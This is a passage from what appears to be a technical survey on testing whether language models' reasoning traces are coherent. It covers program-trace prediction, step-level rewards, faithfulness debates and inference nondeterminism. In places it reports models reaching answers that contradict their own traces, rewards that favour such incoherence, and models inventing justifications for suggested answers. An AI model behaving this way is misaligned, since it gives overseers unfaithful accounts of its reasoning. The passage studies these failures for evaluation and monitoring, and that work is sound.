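QwQ's drop from 98% to 7% on final states looks like strong evidence of habit, since it still scored 86% with the unfamiliar script. Reasoning step by step didn't prevent a similar drop in other models. Llama 3.3 70B, when prompted to reason this way, scored 77% with the usual symbols and 2% with swapped ones.

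However, the notation also matters. Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formal styles, and QwQ scored 71% with swapped symbols in the other style. It could evidently follow rules that conflicted with the symbols' usual meanings quite often when they were written in that style. The swap barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, on short programs, so the paper's title is too sweeping.

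Every model did worse on longer programs. On large, randomly generated programs, Gemini scored 69% with the usual symbols, 39% with swapped ones and 47% with unfamiliar ones. Here the unfamiliar symbols lowered the score almost as much as the swapped ones, so most of the loss may come from the difficulty of applying new rules many times, and less of it from interference by the symbols' usual meanings.

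Scores for full traces are low partly because one error anywhere makes the whole trace wrong. A typical trace for the short programs has about 20 steps, so a model with an accuracy of about 94% per step would score 32%, as Gemini did.

This design could also improve the coherence check. A tester could resume the program from each of the model's states twice, once under the supplied rules and once under the usual ones, and see which result matches the model's next state. That would show at which steps the model reverted to the usual rules.

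### Rewarding each predicted state

In *StepCodeReasoner*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the problem through training. They used a language model to add print statements at important points in programs, then ran the programs to get the true values. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about each printed value, predict it, and then give the final answer. A correct final answer earns 1 point, and correct intermediate values together earn up to 1 more. The training method also gives a correct value extra credit when the values after it are correct.

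Wang and colleagues write that this supervision works by "effectively eliminating the possibility of achieving the correct answer through flawed reasoning". Their own results don't support this:

| Model | Intermediate values right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with rewards for final answers only | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

The gap shrank from 18 points to 11, which is a real improvement. But 19.3% of the intermediate values were still wrong, while only 8.4% of the answers were. Even if every value behind a wrong answer was wrong, the rest must have come from responses with right answers. So in roughly 11% of cases or more, the model reached the right answer despite at least one wrong value. (This is approximate because some programs have more printed values than others.)

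The reward can give a high score to an answer that contradicts the model's own trace. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the function builds a string from several parts. The model gets two of the parts wrong and predicts a wrong return value, but then gives the correct string as its answer and earns 1.48 points out of 2. In another example, the model also gets three intermediate values right, but its final answer matches the wrong return value it predicted, and it earns only 0.48.

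The incoherent response therefore gets three times the reward of the coherent one. This makes sense if the goal is right answers, but it rewards the model for giving an answer that doesn't follow from its own trace. Rewarding a right answer only when it also follows from the model's last state would remove this particular incentive.

The reward also doesn't cover what happens inside loops. Wang and colleagues don't allow print statements there, because the traces would get too long. In the even-number function, the model would have to predict the total after the loop, but not the running totals 0, 4 and 10. This may partly explain why the trained model got 82.3% of REval's questions about variables right but only 63.1% of those about the next line.

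The model also does not need the trace for most of its answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the print statements and asked for the answer directly, the model's average score on CRUXEval's input and output tasks fell only from 91.1% to 84.8%.

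## What the check assumes about execution, and where reasoning in words differs

An interpreter can determine whether an output follows from a predicted state because program execution has several properties that make this possible. Reasoning in words has only some of them. When one is missing, the check can flag an answer that does follow from the steps or pass one that doesn't.

### A refund request

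Suppose a shop gives full refunds within 30 days, but only for items in new condition, and the manager may make exceptions. On day 20, a customer asks for a refund on headphones that they have taken out of the box and tried once. The shop has a language model recommend what to do, and it writes:

1. The customer is asking on day 20, so the request is in time.
2. The customer has opened the item, so it isn't in new condition.
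3. The shop should refuse the refund.
4. Actually, the customer only tried the headphones once, so an exception could be fair.
5. Recommendation: ask the manager about an exception.

Step 2 relies on an unstated premise, that an opened item isn't in new condition. After step 2, the model could reasonably recommend either refusing or asking the manager. It first recommends refusing, then reverses that recommendation.

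A programmer could write the standard part of the policy as code:

```python
def refund_due(day, opened):
    in_time = day <= 30
    new_condition = not opened
    return in_time and new_condition
```

The function returns False for day 20 and an opened item. The premise about opened items now has its own line. The function leaves out exceptions because the policy gives no rule for them.

### Seven assumptions

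The check from the earlier sections works on code because of these assumptions:

1. Each state has exactly one successor.
2. The state is complete, so it holds everything the rest of the run needs.
3. The tester knows the transition rule, and it stays the same throughout the run.
4. Each name has one meaning.
5. The trace skips no steps.
6. Later steps don't withdraw earlier ones.
7. The output depends only on the last state.

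Reasoning in words often breaks the assumption that each step has only one valid next step. A tester who expects "refuse" after step 2 would wrongly flag "ask the manager". The order of steps can also vary, since the model could have mentioned the opened box before the date. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) accepts any order in which each step comes after the steps it depends on.

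Whether the written steps are complete depends on who reads them. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. Only the text carries over from one word to the next, so the text so far, including the question, is the model's complete state. But only the same model can reliably resume from it, because the text need not spell out what another reader would need to know, and that reader has to guess the rest. A reader who is strict about gaps will raise false alarms, and one who fills them generously will miss failures, since almost any recommendation follows if the reader may add a convenient fact about the manager. Users of deployed products may have even less to go on, because they often don't see the full chain of thought, as *When Reasoning looks like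 Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes.

Python's rules are public and don't change during a run. The shop's policy is only partly like this, because "may make exceptions" doesn't specify when the manager should make them. A grader with firm views on fairness would wrongly flag some steps as errors. The standard can also change partway through an argument. If a model counts the 30 days from purchase in one step and from delivery in another, a grader who checks each step separately may accept both and miss the inconsistency.

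Shifts in a word's meaning also mostly cause missed failures. A model might write that the headphones are new because the customer bought them 20 days ago, and conclude that they are in new condition. Each sentence sounds fine, but "new" means "recent" in the first and "unused" in the second. A program's variable can also change value during a run, but the interpreter always uses the current value.

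The opposite problem would arise if a model used words or numbers in a private code. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To get the next number, you multiply the list so far by itself in reverse order and add up the products, so the 42 comes from

$$1\times14 + 1\times5 + 2\times2 + 5\times1 + 14\times1 = 42$$

Levy and colleagues imagine a system that writes every number with 10 added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtracts the 10 whenever it calculates. It would correctly answer 42, but a tester who took its numbers literally would expect 1002 and raise a false alarm. They also suggest that models might use words in their ordinary senses because models learn from huge amounts of human text.

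When a tester resumes a program, the interpreter fills in any skipped steps, so skipping them is harmless. Skipped steps matter in prose because nothing fills them in automatically. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's text may contain a conclusion without the reasoning that justifies it, and that a text can be divided into steps in more than one way. Requiring each sentence to follow directly from the one before would wrongly flag most ordinary writing, but filling in every gap would hide real failures.

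When a program replaces a value, it doesn't imply that the old one was wrong. The running total in the even-number function goes from 4 to 10, but 4 was correct at the time. A model reasoning in words can also take a statement back, as it does when it abandons the refusal in step 3. A tester who resumes from step 3 should get the answer "refuse", and so would wrongly flag the recommendation to ask the manager as incoherent. But a tester who assumes that later statements always replace earlier ones will miss genuine contradictions.

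The last assumption also fails for most arguments. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) represents a chain of thought as a network in which each step, and the answer, depends on a set of earlier steps. The final recommendation about the headphones depends on steps 1, 2 and 4. Step 4 alone doesn't show whether the request was in time, so a tester who loaded only that step could raise a false alarm.

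The model can also still read the question while it writes its answer. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that in 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested and rejected the idea that a question affects the answer only through the reasoning text. As with code, a response can therefore pass the check and still be unfaithful.

### What can replace a single next state

For code, the tester checks whether $\hat{s}_{t+1} = T(\hat{s}_t)$, meaning that the next predicted state is the one the transition rule gives. For prose, let $x$ be the question with any policy or facts it supplies, and let $c_1, \dots, c_t$ be the claims the model has made so far and not withdrawn. There are three common replacements:

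- The next claim belongs to a set of permitted successors: $c_{t+1} \in A(x, c_1, \dots, c_t)$.
- The earlier claims entail the next one, meaning that it must be true if they are: $x, c_1, \dots, c_t \models c_{t+1}$.
- The next claim has a certain probability given the earlier ones: $P(c_{t+1} \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_t)$.

The first two give different verdicts on what the model might write after step 2:

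| Next claim | Permitted? | Entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy doesn't entitle the customer to a refund | yes | yes |
| The shop should refuse the refund | yes | no |
| The shop should ask the manager about an exception | yes | no |
| The policy entitles the customer to a refund | no | no |

A set of permitted successors handles discretion well, but someone has to decide what belongs in it. It certifies only that a step was on the list. Zhang and colleagues show how little that can mean. Their example asks for how many whole numbers $k$ from −300 to 300 the equation $2\log(x-1) = \log k$ has exactly one real solution. Using four responses from a small Llama model, they drew a graph of 11 claims with arrows showing which claims depend on which. If the model has already stated $v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}$, the claims that can come next are

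$$\{v : \mathrm{pa}(v) \subseteq \{v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\},\; v \notin \{v_1, \dots, v_{t-1}\}\}$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(v)$ is the set of claims that $v$ directly depends on. In other words, a claim can come next if the model has stated everything it depends on and hasn't stated it already. After listing what the problem gives, the model can go on to the restriction that $x$ must exceed 1, or square $x-1$ to get $(x-1)^2 = k$.

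But the graph also includes the false claim that every $k$ gives two solutions, which leads to the wrong answer of 0 instead of 300. A response can therefore follow the transition rule at every step and still reach a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard, which they call perfect reasoning. The final answer must be correct, and every other claim must support a later one. Applying this standard requires knowing the correct answer. It also marks down a correct response for including a dead end, even if the model properly dropped it.

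Entailment guarantees more, because an entailed conclusion is true whenever the premises are, whatever order the steps came in. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) applied this test to short logic problems. For each sentence in a chain of thought, a program checked whether the sentence could be proved from the given facts and earlier conclusions, and if so, in how many steps. A sentence that needed several steps was valid but skipped the intermediate ones, so the program could mark a gap rather than an error. The program also separated correct steps from "misleading" ones, which are valid but stray from the reference proof.

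Entailment is too strict a test for the refund case. The policy leaves the choice open, so neither recommendation follows from it, and a grader who required entailment would flag both. The grader could instead ask whether the policy entails that the shop *may* refuse or *may* ask the manager. If it does, the recommendation is allowed, which is the most the policy can support.

Contradictions are a bigger problem for entailment. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every claim. If a grader leaves both "the item is in new condition" and "the item isn't in new condition" among the premises, every later step passes. So the grader has to remove the claims the model has retracted before testing any step.

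A probability gives the weakest guarantee that a step is correct. *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (2023) models a chain of thought as a random process in which each message depends on all the earlier messages and on a hidden intention. If a model recommends asking the manager in 60 of 100 runs and refusing in 40, the tester learns how often the model makes each recommendation, but both are acceptable. A common mistake can be more probable than an original but correct step. Estimating these probabilities also takes repeated runs, and the answers vary even when the question stays the same.

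The tester must then decide which differently worded steps count as the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) merges two partial chains of thought into one state if their similarity score passes a threshold. Program states need no such threshold because they are either equal or not. Text about an opened box and text about an unopened one can get a high similarity score, even though the refund depends on whether the box was opened.

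A tester can also compare a model's answers to related questions. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a score that is 0 if a required relation between the inputs carries over to the outputs, and −1 if it doesn't. The tester chooses the relation, such as requiring that two requests that differ only in the customer's name get the same recommendation. This needs no correct answer, so it suits cases that call for discretion. But a model that refused every refund would get a perfect score, so Pres and colleagues recommend combining the score with an ordinary measure of performance to rule out such trivial solutions.

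### Withdrawn claims and unresolved contradictions

A withdrawn claim should be dropped from the premises, while a contradicted one should count against the response, so graders need to tell them apart. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on finding the best explanation for some evidence and had a language model grade the reasoning step by step. Its grading instructions treat both cases as claims that turn out to be wrong and separate them by whether the model acknowledges the problem. A step is an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges the conflict. The model backtracks when it explicitly recognizes an error in its earlier reasoning and changes direction. Raising an option and then rejecting it on the evidence counts as neither.

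The refund case doesn't fit these definitions neatly. Refusing was an acceptable recommendation, so the model wasn't correcting an error when it changed its answer. The word "Actually" makes it clear enough to a human reader that the model withdrew that recommendation, but a grader who followed the instructions literally might not count it as backtracking.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, give a more detailed test for contradictions, which they apply to final answers about images. Two statements form a "hard contradiction" only if all of these hold:

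- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They assume the same conditions, time and way of measuring.
- They can't both be true.
- The model hasn't withdrawn either one or offered it only as an alternative.
- Both remain part of the answer.

In one example of a contradiction, a model identifies a person as the fourth in its list and then concludes "therefore, the fifth". Hedged statements and statements about different conditions don't count as contradictions, so "The standard policy rules out a refund, but the manager could allow one" is not a contradiction.

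Silent corrections are harder to test because the result depends on which value the tester resumes from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16, then uses the correct length of 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. The other sides are 5 and 12, so the perimeter is 30. If a tester resumes from the 16, the perimeter comes to 33 and the model's answer looks incoherent. If the tester resumes from the 13, it comes to 30 and the answer looks fine. Under the definition from Salimi and colleagues, the 16 is an unresolved contradiction because the model never acknowledged it. That seems right, since a reader who relied on the 16 would have no warning that the model had dropped it.

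Current graders don't apply such definitions very reliably. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared several language models with human annotators on 2,500 responses. The models' F1 scores were between 56.1% and 62.5% for contradictions, and over 90% for stray working in a final answer. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were real with the share of real cases that were flagged. Human annotators had marked fewer than half of the contradictions that one grader, Hy3, flagged. The researchers deliberately included many responses on which graders disagreed, so accuracy on typical responses may be higher.

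Salimi and colleagues checked samples of their grader's output but didn't measure its accuracy systematically. They report that unresolved contradictions were more common in incorrect responses from the first steps. Their worked example doesn't illustrate this well. The model blames the wrong suspect for a theft, based on weak evidence, and sticks to that conclusion throughout. The reasoning is poor, but no two statements clearly contradict each other. If the grader also counted weak evidence as contradiction, the finding wouldn't be about contradictions alone. Backtracking was also more common in incorrect responses, especially around the middle, so a model that openly corrects itself won't necessarily reach the right answer.

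### A 95% accurate grader and a 40-step argument

Even small error rates matter when a grader has to judge every step. Suppose a grader is right about each step 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes all 40 steps of a flawless argument is

$$0.95^{40} \approx 0.13$$

So the checker would wrongly flag about 87% of flawless arguments. To pass 90% of them, it would need to be right about 99.7% of the time on each step. An interpreter avoids this problem because it applies the rules of the programming language exactly, however long the trace.

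The tester would learn very little from a flag. The same grader flags at least one step in about 99% of arguments that have one bad step. Suppose half of all arguments are flawless and the other half have one bad step. Then only about 53% of flagged arguments are flawed, barely more than the 50% of all arguments that are. A pass is much more informative, because about 95% of the arguments that pass are flawless, but only about 7% of all arguments pass.

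Allowing a few flags per argument doesn't help much either, because a flawless argument would get 2 flags on average and one with a single bad step would get 2.9.

Real errors are probably not independent. If a grader makes most of its errors on questions of discretion, it could pass nearly all arguments about dates and prices while flagging nearly all arguments about exceptions. More of the flawless arguments would pass overall than if errors were independent, but the tester would learn least about the cases where an interpreter can't help.

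### Programs that vary, and prose that hardly does

Code and prose differ less sharply than the seven assumptions suggest, because many programs can behave differently from one run to the next. They may use random numbers, read the clock, or run several tasks at once in an order that varies. Even a Python program that prints a set of words can print them in a different order each time.

Testers can often deal with this by adding to the state. If they record the seed, the starting value for a random number generator, the program produces the same "random" numbers again. Levy and colleagues do this for language models, treating the seed as part of the input so that each word follows from what came before. In such cases, the program seemed to have several successors only because the tester's description of the state was incomplete.

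Some of the manager's discretion may be like this. If the manager always makes an exception for headphones that a customer has tried only once, a tester who knew this could add it to the policy, and the case would have one right outcome. But if the manager is free to decide either way, no extra information will produce a rule. Code can also leave choices open. C, for example, doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so a tester may need a set of permitted successors there too.

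But much reasoning in words is close to deterministic. Arithmetic has one right answer, and so do most date rules and eligibility tests. Step 1 of the refund compares 20 with 30, and a tester could run it as code.

How close reasoning in words comes to execution can depend on the case as well as the rule. The policy doesn't specify whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery. This makes no difference to a request made 20 days after purchase, which is in time either way because delivery can only have come later. If the customer had asked 32 days after purchase and 28 days after delivery, the two readings would give different answers. A tester could run both versions and ask for a human judgment only when their results differ.

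This suggests splitting the check. Code can test the date and the standard policy, and a list of permitted recommendations can cover the rest. The tester would catch a wrong date or a claim that the policy guarantees a refund, without penalizing the model for choosing either of two acceptable recommendations. Someone still has to turn the model's sentences into inputs for the code, which introduces errors.

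### Whether to read the text as reasoning at all

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that testers shouldn't treat this text as reasoning at all. They say that writing it helps a model reach the right answer, but that the words needn't mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Part of their evidence is that small models trained to solve mazes could do as well or better when each maze in their training data was paired with the working for a different maze. On this view, phrases such as "wait" or "aha" imitate human writing and don't show what the model is doing.

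Kambhampati and colleagues also think the reasoning text does harm. In an experiment, people who couldn't check the model's answers themselves trusted them more when shown its reasoning or a summary of it, whether or not the answers were correct. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend verifying the solution itself. They make an exception for commitments outside the model, such as calls to other software, because their meaning must not depend on the model.

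Verifying the solution is good advice for a maze or a program's output. It's less useful for the refund, where no verifier can check whether asking the manager was correct, and the manager needs the reasons to decide. The coherence check is still worthwhile under this argument, because Kambhampati and colleagues say their main question is whether the text leads to the solution in any logical way, and they rely on studies that tested this and found it often didn't.

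Barez and colleagues take a milder position. They want researchers to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but not to treat them as explanations without further tests. For a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation, they require four things:

- Each step makes a difference to the conclusion.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning rather than on something else.
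- The text includes all the critical causes of the answer.
- The reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as logic or law.

They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought relied on the text as an account of the model's actual reasoning, although a language model classified the papers. They also describe how a tester could detect different failures. A silent correction is visible in the text, so a coherence check could catch it. If a model adopts an answer suggested in the prompt and invents a justification, the tester has to change the prompt to find out. If the model uses a hidden shortcut and describes a different method that also works, the tester has to look inside the model.

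Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that critics often mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. They repeated the test that adds a suggested answer to a question and checks whether the model adopts it without saying so. With three small models, this test classified at least 80% of the changed answers as unfaithful. But when they sampled 16 responses per question, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned a professor's suggestion at least once in close to 90% of cases. They take this as a sign that many of the original responses were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

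The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra samples made little difference when the suggestion came as metadata or as a mark beside an option. Even for Gemma, the result is only a partial defense, because a reader normally sees one response, and a mention of the professor in another doesn't make the one they see more complete.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposes a weaker standard instead. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks requiring memory or planning, not as a full account of how the model reached its answer. The practical question is then whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor the model, and METR's experiments suggest that it might. Levy and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that the text carries the model's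 intermediate results but warn that it may omit the calculations behind them.

A coherence check can be useful on any of these views because it tests the written argument. If the recommendation about the headphones doesn't follow from the stated reasons, the manager shouldn't rely on those reasons, whatever role they played inside the model. If it does follow, the manager can judge the argument on its merits.

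## How much a model's answers vary when nothing in the question changes

An interpreter that resumes the even-number function from a total of 10 returns 20 every time, but the language model that supplied the 10 might write 11 if the tester sent the same prompt again. The main causes of this variation are random sampling, rounding, and the way servers group requests.

### Random sampling

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

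$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose the only real candidates for the total are "10", with a logit of 3, and "11", with a logit of 2. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "10" about 73% of the time. At 0.5, it does so about 88% of the time. A temperature of 0 means that the model always takes the top-scoring token, which is known as greedy decoding.

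Recording the random seed makes a sampled run repeatable only if the model, the prompt and the arithmetic also stay the same, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. Testers can't always use the temperature setting to turn sampling off instead. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting, and DeepSeek's accept it but it has no effect.

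### Rounding and other people's requests

Greedy decoding can still vary because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. Many models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which has no numbers between 1 and about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
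- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

A model adds up many products for every token, so changing the order of addition can shift its logits slightly. This matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word, and the model generated the rest of its answer from different text.

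Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the changing order to batching. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. The paper also quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues that gives a common explanation, which is that the GPU's many parallel parts finish at unpredictable times. It disputes this because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time.

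A server can therefore be deterministic given all the requests it receives, but seem random to a user who sees only one of them. The other requests in the batch can affect the result, but like an unrecorded seed, they aren't part of the state the tester can see.

### How much the answers change

Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding under 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. These are the standard deviations across setups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems:

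| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (points) | Accuracy in 32-bit format (points) | Response length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 119 |

The reasoning models vary more, partly because longer responses contain more near-ties. They were allowed up to 32,768 tokens, compared with 2,048 for the other two models, which inflates the difference in length. The 9.15 points are equivalent to just under three problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points, even though over 90% of its responses differed somewhere between setups. But a stable average can hide answers that changed from right to wrong and others that changed from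 wrong to right.

Later measurements confirm that near-ties are the most sensitive to small changes. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, repeated prompts 50 times while varying the other requests that ran alongside them. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. This follows from the formula above, because at a temperature of 1, a small change $\Delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is about 25 times larger at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.99$.

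*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's top token at each step when it ran alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% where the top two logits were closest.

As batch size increased, variation grew in the tests by Fu and colleagues, tended to shrink in those by Yuan and colleagues, and barely changed in those by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. The tests measured different things, so a tester can't assume that a smaller batch will reduce variation.

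### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy, batch-invariant computation, is to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 were identical throughout.

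Making operations batch-invariant made a smaller model take 42 seconds instead of 26 for a set of requests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running models, cut the slowdown from about 62% to 34%. The method in *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shapes of the calculations fixed instead of making every operation batch-invariant, and processes 15–324% more text than batch-invariant methods in the same time.

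Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to eliminate this variation by penalizing near-ties during training. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced the number of changed tokens from 197 to 128 and the share of responses that changed from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining changes happened at gaps as wide as before, so the training made changes rarer but did not rule them out.

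Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same answer on different hardware, after a software update, or with a different sampling seed. Fixing the batch size alone leaves another problem, because servers often save calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this with greedy decoding and one request at a time. With reuse turned off, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning it on changed between 36% and 91% of multi-step tasks, depending on the setup. Restoring the saved calculations to the same state made the runs repeatable again. (Thinking Machines Lab says its approach must cover this case too, by keeping the order of addition the same however the server divides up a prompt.)

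A tester who asks several questions about one program usually begins each prompt with the same code. Opening a fresh session may not clear the calculations the server saved for that code, so an earlier question could affect a later answer.

Most of these changes don't affect whether an answer is right. On 500 mathematics problems, reuse changed the text of 45.4% of a compressed Qwen model's responses, but only 12 answers switched between right and wrong. The tester should therefore score consistency by comparing values, not wording.

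### How noise lowers a consistency score

When a tester asks for the state and the output in separate runs, as REval does, random variation can make them disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the total as 10 in 80% of runs and 11 in 20%. Asked separately for the output, it answers 20 in 80% of runs and 22 in 20%. Doubling the totals gives exactly the same distribution as the outputs. Yet a randomly chosen total and output disagree in

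$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$$

of cases. If the model wrote both in one response and always doubled its own total, they would never disagree.

Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, separate noise from lasting inconsistency in a similar case. They ask a model separately for the probability of a claim and of its opposite. The two should add up to 1. If each answer is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, the averages add up to 1, but the sum of a single pair is off by 0.3 on average. Real models also had a lasting inconsistency. In one test, a small Qwen model's paired answers added up to 1.18 on average, and the inconsistency persisted when they sampled repeatedly.

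### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate of disagreement when the same model answers the same question repeatedly. For program tracing, a tester can estimate it like this:

1. For each program, ask for the state twice and the output twice, in four separate runs with the same settings.
2. Resume the program from each predicted state to get the output it implies.
3. Count how often the two implied outputs differ, and how often the two direct outputs differ. The average of these rates is the noise floor.
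4. Count how often an implied output differs from a direct one. This is the observed disagreement.
5. Subtract the noise floor from the observed disagreement.

To see why this works, let $a(v)$ be the probability that the model's state implies output $v$, and $b(v)$ the probability that it gives $v$ when asked directly. If the runs are independent, the observed disagreement $D$ and the noise floor $N$ have expected values

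$$D = 1 - \sum_v a(v)\,b(v), \qquad N = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left[a(v)^2 + b(v)^2\right]$$

and so

$$D - N = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \left[a(v) - b(v)\right]^2$$

The difference is zero exactly when the two distributions match. In the 80/20 example, $D$ and $N$ are both 32%.

Here are invented results for two models on 200 programs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Two implied outputs differ | 12% | 20% |
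| Two direct outputs differ | 8% | 22% |
| Noise floor | 10% | 21% |
| Implied and direct outputs differ | 22% | 22% |
| Disagreement above the floor | 12 points | 1 point |

Both models would get an ordinary consistency score of 78%. But model A's outputs conflict with its states far more often than its answers vary between repeated runs, while model B's conflict rate is about what noise alone would produce. With 200 programs, the standard error of the last row is roughly 3 to 4 points, so only model A's result is clearly above zero.

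A result of zero doesn't establish coherence, because Model B might have no tendency to derive its output from its state and still make the same mistakes equally often in both kinds of question.

The tester should measure how much answers vary when nothing changes on the same questions used for the score, because this variation differs by task. *Merlin* (2026) sent each prompt three times to four companies' models at a temperature of 0. Scores never changed on 40 examples of finding information in a long text, but changed on 4 of 40 classification examples.

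A tester who repeats only the cases that disagreed will underestimate the true rate of disagreement. Some of those disagreements will disappear on a second try, but the tester will miss the agreements that would have turned into disagreements. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which compared models' answers with their own later evaluations of them, disagreements were less stable than agreements over five repetitions.

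Repeating the exact same question can also understate the noise, because questions about a state and questions about an output necessarily use different words. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0, and at most 2.7% of tasks ever changed between right and wrong. They report that harmless rewording had 11 to 58 times as much effect as rerunning. However, this ratio compares the spread of results on single tasks with the spread of whole-benchmark scores, which is naturally much smaller.

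In a rough comparison of their figures, rewording the question changed about 3% of results for both a small Llama model and Gemini, while rerunning it changed about 0.1% and 1%, respectively. For a larger Llama model, both rates were about 1%. Because rewording sometimes changes many more results than rerunning, a careful tester would also ask each question in two equivalent ways to measure a second baseline.

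### Variation in the model and choice in the subject

The noise floor measures how much a model's answers vary, not how many are right. A model may answer 10 on some runs and 11 on others when only 10 is correct, or refuse the headphones refund every time when asking the manager is also acceptable. For questions like the refund, if the model's stated reasons permit both recommendations, the tester should not count either as a disagreement.

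### Whether to suppress the variation

Thinking Machines Lab treats unexplained variation as a bug. The variation makes failures hard to reproduce, and it can also disrupt reinforcement learning if the software that generates responses rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model on those responses. In one of the lab's experiments, training collapsed under such a mismatch but went smoothly when the two programs' numerical results matched exactly. A standard correction for the mismatch also worked.

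*Stochastic CHAOS* argues the opposite, that "deterministic inference kills". It says that a language model defines a range of possible responses with different probabilities, and that reducing them to one hides the model's uncertainty, its alternative lines of reasoning, and its rare but dangerous outputs. It prefers to keep the distribution of responses and their meaning stable, even if the exact words change.

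Variation between runs can help predict whether a model's answers are right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on the same tasks, for 8,000 runs in all. On tasks where a model took at most two different sequences of actions across its runs, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% on tasks where it took four or more. Part of this gap arises because hard tasks cause both variation and errors. Among easy tasks, the gap was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini but absent for Claude, which got over 90% right either way.

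But the evidence in *Stochastic CHAOS* mainly supports sampling many responses instead of relying on a single greedy one, and a tester can do that with batch-invariant computation. Using a nonzero temperature and a different recorded seed for each run shows the range of the model's answers and still lets the tester replay any incoherent response exactly.

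## Training experiments in which every reasoning step can be checked

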